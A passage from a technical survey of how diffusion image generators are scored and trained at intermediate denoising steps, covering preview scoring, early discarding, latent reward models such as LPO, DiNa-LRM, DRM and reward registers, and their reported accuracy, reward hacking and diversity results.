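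After the system repeatedly continues from a single image, the new candidates share its layout and differ little, so their similarity is not necessarily a fault in the judge. Images from different random starts can remain different to the end. SPO relies on similarity because two versions of the same latent differ mainly in detail, which is what it aims to improve. With SDXL, a stronger generator, the differences after one step were too small to be useful, so Liang and colleagues let each candidate run for four steps before comparing them.

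PARM, the reward model that Guo and colleagues propose, first checks whether an image is clear enough to judge, a point usually reached between stages 8 and 12. It then drops candidates that seem unlikely to turn out well and selects from the finished images. Combined with preference training, PARM raised the GenEval score to 77%. A similar combination that scored only finished images reached 75%, so scoring unfinished images added little.

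### Discarding weak images early

As with text, a preview score can be too inaccurate to identify the best image but still accurate enough to discard weak ones. Guimarães and Perona tested this with a budget equal to four complete images. They started eight images, kept four a quarter of the way through, then kept two at the midpoint and finished them. ImageReward scored the previews and chose the final image. The table compares this method with best-of-four, using GenEval and human ratings of how well the images matched their prompts.

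| Generator | GenEval, best-of-four | GenEval, early discarding | Human rating, best-of-four | Human rating, early discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.542 | 0.574 | 0.594 | 0.624 |
| SDXL | 0.629 | 0.645 | 0.682 | 0.713 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.747 | 0.747 | 0.831 | 0.841 |

ImageReward's scores contain useful information well before the last quarter of denoising, where Xu and colleagues considered them reliable. If the preview scores had been useless, the last two images would have been a random pair, and the method would have done no better than best-of-two. The gains were just as large for the oldest of the three generators, so better generators can't be the whole explanation.

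Relying more heavily on preview scores worked less well. Guimarães and Perona also tested DSearch, which repeatedly branches from high-scoring previews. Compared with best-of-four on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DSearch raised the average ImageReward score of the final images from 0.655 to 0.783 but lowered their human rating from 0.594 to 0.514. This looks like reward hacking, although the extra randomness needed for branching may also have affected quality.

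### Scoring only the late steps

The simplest way to avoid scoring poor previews is to wait until later denoising steps, when the previews are good. Xu and colleagues took this approach in ReFL, a method for training diffusion models. ReFL runs the model to a random step between 30 and 40, computes the preview, and adjusts the model to raise the preview's score. Training on the last step alone was unstable. *OneReward* (2025), which trains a model to edit selected parts of images, draws on the same idea.

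By the late denoising steps, the layout is largely fixed, so training on them can do little to correct a missing object or a bad composition. It can still change colour and texture, which makes reward hacking more likely. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the image generator FLUX.1-dev to raise its PickScore, one on the noisiest quarter of the process, one on the least noisy quarter and one on all of it. For 200 prompts, annotators compared the three images and marked the worst if it was oversaturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. They marked the version trained on late steps significantly more often. The version trained on the whole process, which includes the late steps, also had a considerable rate of these faults.

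Shen and colleagues attribute this result to PickScore's bias towards smooth images. They also report that PickScore is biased towards purple images, HPSv2 towards reddish ones and ImageReward towards overexposed ones. Inaccurate previews can't explain the result, because late previews are the most accurate. The late steps control the features that these models overrate, so a policy trained on those steps can raise its score without making a better picture, and accurate previews make the biases easier to exploit.

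### Running the denoising further

A system can also finish more of the image before scoring it. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) runs several more denoising steps on a noisy latent, without adding randomness, and scores the clearer image. It then rewards each step of the original process for the improvement in score. With one extra step, the method reduces to the ordinary preview.

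The preview takes almost no extra computation, but further denoising takes much more. If a generator takes 20 steps and each intermediate latent needs five more, scoring them all requires about 100 additional runs of the diffusion model. The runs can be done in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

The result also represents only one possible ending. This works well in the cat example, because either ending scores 0.9. But if half of the endings would score 0.9 and half 0.1, a single ending gives one of those scores instead of the average, 0.5. Estimating that average would take several random endings, as with rollouts in mathematics.

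*TDM-R1* (2026) avoids this problem by using a deterministic generator that needs only a few steps. Each noisy latent then leads to exactly one finished image, so that image's score is also the correct score for the latent. But every latent on the way to that image gets the same score, so the scores can't show which step made the image good or bad.

Deterministic generation also prevents methods such as SPO from sampling different continuations of one latent. Adding randomness to a flow-matching model can reduce quality. In a test by Yu and colleagues, a random version received much lower rewards than the deterministic one, even with three times as many steps.

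### Starting from a clean image with known noise

For training, developers can avoid most of the blur by starting at the other end. In Direct-Align, Shen and colleagues first generate a finished image and add noise that they have recorded. Subtracting all of that noise would recover the image exactly, but the result would not depend on the diffusion model, so there would be nothing to train. They therefore let the model predict a small part of the noise, $\Delta\sigma$, and use the recorded noise for the rest:

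$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (\sigma_t - \Delta\sigma)\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t}.$$

The error in the preview is now $\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\alpha_t}(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta)$. When $\sigma_t = 0.95$ and $\alpha_t = 0.05$, an ordinary preview multiplies the error in the predicted noise by 19, while this one multiplies it by 0.5 if $\Delta\sigma = 0.025$. Shen and colleagues could recover the coarse structure of images that were 95% noise, so they could train on early steps as well as late ones.

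The method needs a finished image before it can score a noisy version of it, so it can't help a system decide which half-finished images to discard. Its clear previews show the original picture with a small change made by the diffusion model, not a prediction of how an unfinished image will turn out. Needing a finished image adds only modest compute in training, since Direct-Align and ReFL each took 16 GPU-hours.

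A clearer preview also doesn't correct the reward model's biases. The table shows the share of FLUX.1-dev images that people rated excellent after the model was trained with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. DRaFT is another method that trains only on the last few steps.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 score | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
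| DRaFT | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Direct-Align with relative scores (SRPO) | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

Direct-Align alone raised the reward but lowered the human ratings, much as ReFL did. The large improvement came from changing the reward. SRPO scores the same image with two versions of the prompt, one naming a desired quality such as realism and the other an unwanted one, and trains on the difference. Any bias toward smooth or reddish images that affects both scores equally cancels out.

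Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) also start from clean images and add known noise, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They also correct the reward separately, because training on an uncorrected reward tends to make a generator's images increasingly alike, with the same style or the same overexposed look. Their published formula subtracts the model's entire noise prediction, as an ordinary preview does. If their program does the same, knowing the added noise would not by itself make the early previews any clearer.

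## Reward models trained on noisy images

Developers score previews because ordinary reward models are built for clean pictures. A diffusion model doesn't need a preview because it already processes noisy latents at every step and must identify what they show to remove the noise. Several teams have therefore turned the diffusion model itself into a reward model. This avoids blurred previews and the computation needed to decode them, but accuracy still falls at high noise.

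### The Latent Reward Model

An early example is the Latent Reward Model from *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*. It passes a noisy latent through the first half of Stable Diffusion's network and averages the resulting features over the whole picture. A text encoder turns the prompt $p$ into a list of features of the same length. The score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

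$$S(p, x_t) = \tau\,\frac{V \cdot T}{\lVert V\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert}.$$

Here $V$ comes from the latent, $T$ comes from the prompt, and $\tau$ sets the scale. The model also runs the network with an empty prompt and amplifies the difference between the two results to make the score depend more on the prompt.

The training data are pairs of finished images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people marked the better image in each pair. The developers choose a random timestep, add the corresponding amount of noise to both images, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss with the original label. This resembles training on truncated answers, but noise hides an image's fine detail rather than cutting off the end, as truncation does to an answer.

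The same paper uses the scores to train generators with Latent Preference Optimization (LPO). Like SPO, LPO compares versions of the same latent, but it trains on the best and worst versions only if the probability the reward model gives the better one meets a threshold. The threshold ranges from 68% to 75% and is higher at noisier steps. In tests with a fixed threshold, raising it from 65% to 75% improved the generator's PickScore from 21.22 to 21.57, which suggests that the reward model often ranks versions incorrectly when their scores are close.

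### Does noise preserve a preference?

This training assumes that if people prefer one finished image to another, its noisy version is also better than the other's. The assumption can fail. Suppose people prefer image A for its fine detail, although image B matches the prompt better. Heavy noise hides the detail but leaves the layout visible, so the noisy version of B may look better.

The developers checked how often such conflicts might arise by scoring the Pick-a-Pic pairs with automatic measures. Nearly half of the preferred images had a lower aesthetic score than the rejected ones, and about 40% had a lower CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches the prompt. More than 70% scored lower on at least one of the two measures.

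The last figure is less striking than it looks, because with shares of 50% and 40%, 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of preferred images would score lower on at least one measure even if the two were unrelated. The measures also predict people's preferences poorly. On held-out pairs, the aesthetic score favoured the preferred image only 54% of the time and CLIP 62%, so many of the conflicts may be errors in the measures.

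The assumption also matters less if the score is a prediction of which finished image people will prefer. As with truncated answers, a label that ranks the noisy images wrongly can still train the model to make that prediction.

The developers responded by keeping only pairs in which the preferred image matched the prompt at least as well as the other image on two automatic measures and had an aesthetic score at most 0.5 lower. This left 168,539 of 511,840 pairs. The table shows how Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored after training with each version of the reward model.

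| Pairs used to train the reward model | Aesthetic score | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | 5.47 | 42.6% | 20.56 |
| All pairs | 5.77 | 45.7% | 21.49 |
| Preferred image no lower on any measure | 6.39 | 45.8% | 21.61 |
| Aesthetic score up to 0.5 lower (chosen filter) | 5.95 | 48.4% | 21.69 |
| Aesthetic score up to 1 lower | 5.75 | 48.6% | 21.47 |

Training on all pairs, without filtering, produced about four-fifths of the gain in PickScore. The filter had more effect on what the generator learned to favour. Images were more attractive with the strictest filter than with the loosest, but matched their prompts less well. People supplied the labels, but the filter used automatic measures to select which ones to keep, so the reward model partly learned to favour images that score well on those measures.

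### Three newer designs

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, present DiNa-LRM, which adds a scoring network to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it on about 800,000 pairs from HPDv3, a newer preference dataset. Their main change is to make the loss expect less certainty at high noise. If $t$ is the noise level, from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, the predicted probability that people prefer image 1 to image 2 is

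$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{2\,(2t^2 + 0.01)}}\right),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score gap of 0.2 means a 92% chance for clean images but only 55% at a noise level of 0.8. This change raised average accuracy from 70.7% to 71.5%.

DiNa-LRM partly offsets the formula by producing wider score gaps at high noise. On 1,000 test pairs, the preferred image's average lead grew from 0.27 with almost no noise to 1.41 at a noise level of 0.8. Scores from the same step can therefore be compared, but a change in score between steps does not reliably measure progress.

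In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the same generator, remove its last three layers and retrain the rest on 1.4 million comparisons. Their results support the idea that learning to generate images helps a network judge them. After one pass through the data, a version that started from the generator's weights reached 71.9% accuracy on HPDv3, compared with 59.3% for one that started from random weights. After three passes, the randomly initialized version had reached only 63.0%.

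In *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) leave the generator unchanged and add 32 tokens, called registers, which read its internal features but can't alter them. A small network converts the registers into a score. The training labels come from two reward models for finished images, ImageReward and the newer HPSv3, instead of from people.

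### How much accuracy noise costs

Feng and colleagues tested several of these models on 54,170 pairs from four sets of human preferences. They used a noise level of 0.8, at which a latent is 20% image and 80% noise. The table gives average accuracy over the four sets, except for DRM, which its developers tested on HPDv3 alone. DiNa-LRM's developers reported its result at medium noise, using the same four sets.

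| Reward model | Clean images | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 74.8% | | |
| ImageReward | 65.3% | | |
| Latent Reward Model, SDXL version | | | 58.0% (0.8) |
| DiNa-LRM | | 71.5% (0.4) | 66.5% (0.8) |
| Registers, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | | | 68.3% (0.8) |
| Registers, FLUX.1-dev | | | 70.0% (0.8) |
| DRM, on HPDv3 only | 74.0% | 73.0% (0.5) | 65.1% (0.75) |

Medium noise does little harm to accuracy. DRM's accuracy falls by only one percentage point, and DiNa-LRM is more accurate at noise levels between 0.3 and 0.7 than on almost clean images, perhaps because its generator was trained on noisy ones. At high noise, DRM's accuracy is about nine points lower than on clean images, and DiNa-LRM's is five points lower than at medium noise.

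Reward models stay accurate despite so much noise because noise averages out over large areas, which lets them judge an image's layout long before its detail. For example, a feature with a strength of 1 in the clean latent has a strength of 0.2 at a noise level of 0.8. If the feature covers only one position in the latent grid, the noise there is typically about 0.8 and hides it. If it covers 64 positions, averaging over them reduces the noise to about 0.8/√64 = 0.1, so the feature still stands out.

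Nobody has measured how much of the loss is unavoidable. The best result at high noise is 4.8 points below HPSv3's result on clean images, so at most 4.8 points of the loss relative to HPSv3 are unavoidable. Noise would cause a loss of about that size if it made one pair in five impossible to judge and had no effect on the rest, since 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%. Some of DiNa-LRM's loss is avoidable, because the registers did 1.9 points better at the same noise level with a generator from the same family.

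The gap between two reward models reflects more than the effect of noise. Registers trained only on ImageReward's labels reached 66.2% at high noise, slightly better than ImageReward did on clean images. The registers process images with a stronger network, and some of ImageReward's errors probably averaged out in training.

### Noisy finished images and unfinished ones

All these accuracy figures come from finished images with added noise. Scoring a generator's intermediate latents is a different problem, even though they may look similar to noised images.

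Adding noise to a picture destroys information about it, so no reward model could always tell which picture people had preferred. With a deterministic generator, however, a half-denoised latent already determines the final score, although finding that score may require running the generator to the end. A reward model could therefore score the latent without error in principle, but a small network may still make many mistakes.

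The generator's latents may also differ from those in the test. A perfect generator's latents would have the same overall statistics as real images with noise added, but actual generators are imperfect, and developers usually strengthen the prompt's influence, which changes the latents further. Training the generator on the reward model's scores then changes them again.

Test pairs also contain two separate pictures, whereas LPO and similar methods compare several slightly different versions of one latent, so a reward model could do well on the test but compare these versions poorly. DiNa-LRM and the registers are also trained with the same noise on both images in a pair, so an error caused by the noise may cancel out, but drafts from different random starts don't share their noise. When Liu and colleagues judged each test pair ten times with fresh noise at a level of 0.8, an average of 6.3%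 of the judgements went against the majority for that pair.

Feng and colleagues compared the registers' rankings of 800 noisy images with the rankings that HPSv3 and ImageReward gave the clean versions. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.83 and barely changed as the noise level rose from 0.2 to 0.8. If the images came from many prompts, differences between prompts could account for part of the correlation.

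None of these scores is a reliable probability. Feng and colleagues state that their score preserves the ranking of images but does not estimate a calibrated reward. DiNa-LRM's formula does produce a probability, but its loss would make the model overconfident even if training were perfect. For each pair, the loss is $1 - \sqrt{\hat P}$, where $\hat P$ is the probability the model gave to the image people preferred. If people prefer one image in a pair 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts 84%.

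*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) avoids several of these problems. Its value model starts as a copy of the generator and is trained on latents the generator itself produces. The loss is the squared difference between the value model's prediction and the finished image's reward, so the model learns to predict the expected final reward under the current generator. The value model keeps training as the generator changes.

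The paper does not report how accurate the predictions are, but it compares the latent value model with value models that take decoded previews as input. After training with HPSv2.1 as the reward, the generator scored 0.391 with the latent value model and between 0.332 and 0.361 with the preview-based ones. Computing the values took 10 seconds with the latent model and 28 to 35 seconds with the others.

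### Training on a separate score for every step

The usual alternative is to score only the finished image and apply that score to every denoising step. If an image scores above average, training makes all of its steps more likely, including any that made it worse. The table compares this approach with methods that assess each step separately.

| Method with separate assessments | Generator | Measure | Before training | Final result copied to all steps | Separate assessments |
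|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv3 | 8.95 | 10.07 | 10.28 |
| Registers | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | HPSv3 | 8.55 | 10.26 | 11.57 |
| Registers | FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 9.89 | 12.06 | 12.38 |
| LPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | 20.56 | 20.99 | 21.69 |
| LPO | SDXL | PickScore | 21.65 | 22.22 | 22.86 |
| Value model | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv2.1 | 0.175 | 0.360 | 0.364 |

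In every comparison, scoring each step separately did better than copying the final score to every step. The DRM comparison is the most informative because both versions use the same reward model. At each step, the generator produces six candidates, and training favours those that DRM scores above the group's average. Copying the final score gave 84% of the HPSv3 improvement that step scores gave. The clearer benefit of step scores was speed, as Zhang and colleagues report that training with them converged about 3.5 times faster in GPU time.

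In the other comparisons, the methods differ in more than their scoring. Diffusion-DPO, which LPO is compared with, learns from a fixed set of human preferences, while LPO learns from images that the generator is currently producing. The registers give the exact direction in which to change a latent to raise its score, while the competing method learns by trial and error. This helps explain why training with the registers reached the same HPSv3 score with 14 to 33 times less GPU time.

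HPSv3 also supplied labels for the registers, so it is not an independent measure of the result. On two automatic measures of image quality, the registers did better than copying the final score when used with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium but worse with FLUX.1-dev. Five human evaluators rated images for 200 prompts, and LPO beat both SPO and Diffusion-DPO on overall preference, visual appeal and match to the prompt.

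This kind of reward model works only with generators that compress images the same way. The Latent Reward Model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised Stable Diffusion 2.1's GenEval score from 48.6% to 56.0%. When the researchers used it to train SDXL, which has a different compressor, its GenEval score fell from 49.4% to 40.9%.

Researchers disagree about whether preference training should include the earliest steps. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge*, argue that it shouldn't, because early latents have little connection with the final reward. They use the preference reward only in the middle steps. Early on, they reward the generator for moving away from the initial noise, and near the end they penalise it for departing from the original model's images.

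The argument is stronger for copied rewards than for separate ones. A copied reward mixes the effect of an early step with the effects of all later steps, while a reward model that compares candidates at the same step does not. LPO gained most from the noisiest steps, which is hard to explain if scores at those steps are useless.

### Steering without training

The registers can also steer a generator directly. At each step, the system moves the latent in the direction that raises the score fastest, with a push up to 30% as large as the ordinary denoising step. With Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and registers trained to imitate HPSv3, the average HPSv3 score rose from 8.55 to 10.70. The ImageReward score, which was not the target, rose from 1.18 to 1.35. Pushes of the same size towards a closer match with the prompt gave an HPSv3 score of 8.50, so the gain depended on the direction of the push.

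Steering is a better test of scoring unfinished images than the accuracy tests, because the registers scored latents the generator produced partway through generation. Steering only the first 18 of 42 steps, where the noise level is above 0.8, preserved about 80% of the HPSv3 gain. This is partly because the system steers most strongly during those steps.

DRM can steer generation by choosing the best of six candidates at every step. This raised the HPSv3 score from 8.95 to 9.49 but took 3.4 times as long. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with best-of-N run for the same amount of time.

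### Reward hacking and lost diversity

A diffusion model takes a fixed number of steps, so it can't collect extra reward by adding, splitting or merging steps the way language models do. It can still exploit errors in the reward model's scores.

When Liu and colleagues trained a generator on DiNa-LRM's scores for a long time, it began to add people who weren't in the prompt and to drift towards an anime style. Its PickScore, which they had not used in training, stopped rising or fell. However, DiNa-LRM scored only finished images in this run, so the cause was the reward model's preferences rather than scoring at every step. Liu and colleagues also warn that a reward model that scores latents may miss flaws visible only in the pixels.

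The examples of hacking come from update 780, whereas the main training test ended after 150 updates and showed no obvious hacking. Short tests of step scores could also end before the problem appears.

Liang and colleagues found similar behaviour with their value model. When they rewarded only the GenEval score, the generator simplified its compositions and left out backgrounds. A penalty for departing from the original generator delayed this, but images with similar rewards still had similar faults. Adding a human-preference reward delayed the faults and made them milder, but didn't eliminate them. The value model only helps to assign credit for the final reward, so it can't correct a reward that ignores backgrounds.

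Both *GARDO* (2025) and *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) describe reduced diversity as a major consequence of reward hacking in image generators. Yan and colleagues blame copying the final reward to every step, which they think encourages shortcuts. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until its aesthetic score was about 6, then used LPIPS to measure how different its images looked from one another. Higher values mean more diversity.

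| Method | How it rewards steps | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.646 |
| DDPO | Copies the final reward | 0.601 |
| D3PO | Copies the final reward | 0.640 |
| DPOK | Copies the final reward | 0.643 |
| DenseReward | Rewards intermediate steps | 0.548 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | Different reward at each stage | 0.653 |

These results only partly support Yan and colleagues. Two of the three methods that copy the final reward lost almost no diversity, while DenseReward lost much more. Their own method did best, but it also penalises departures from the original model's images, and that penalty alone could preserve diversity.

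There is little evidence on diversity for the reward models that take noisy latents as input. The main training results for LPO, DRM and the registers don't include a measure of it. When DRM was used to choose among six candidates at each step, without training, diversity as measured by LPIPS rose slightly, from 0.650 to 0.662.

Stronger steering with the registers shows a possible early sign of over-optimisation. Doubling the steering strength in the middle of denoising raised HPSv3 only from 10.34 to 10.44, while both measures of image quality fell slightly. The images' distance from the unsteered ones, on a standard measure called FID, also rose from 64.8 to 69.3. Much of that distance is harmless, because changing only the numerical method used for denoising produced distances of 40 to 47 with little change in quality.
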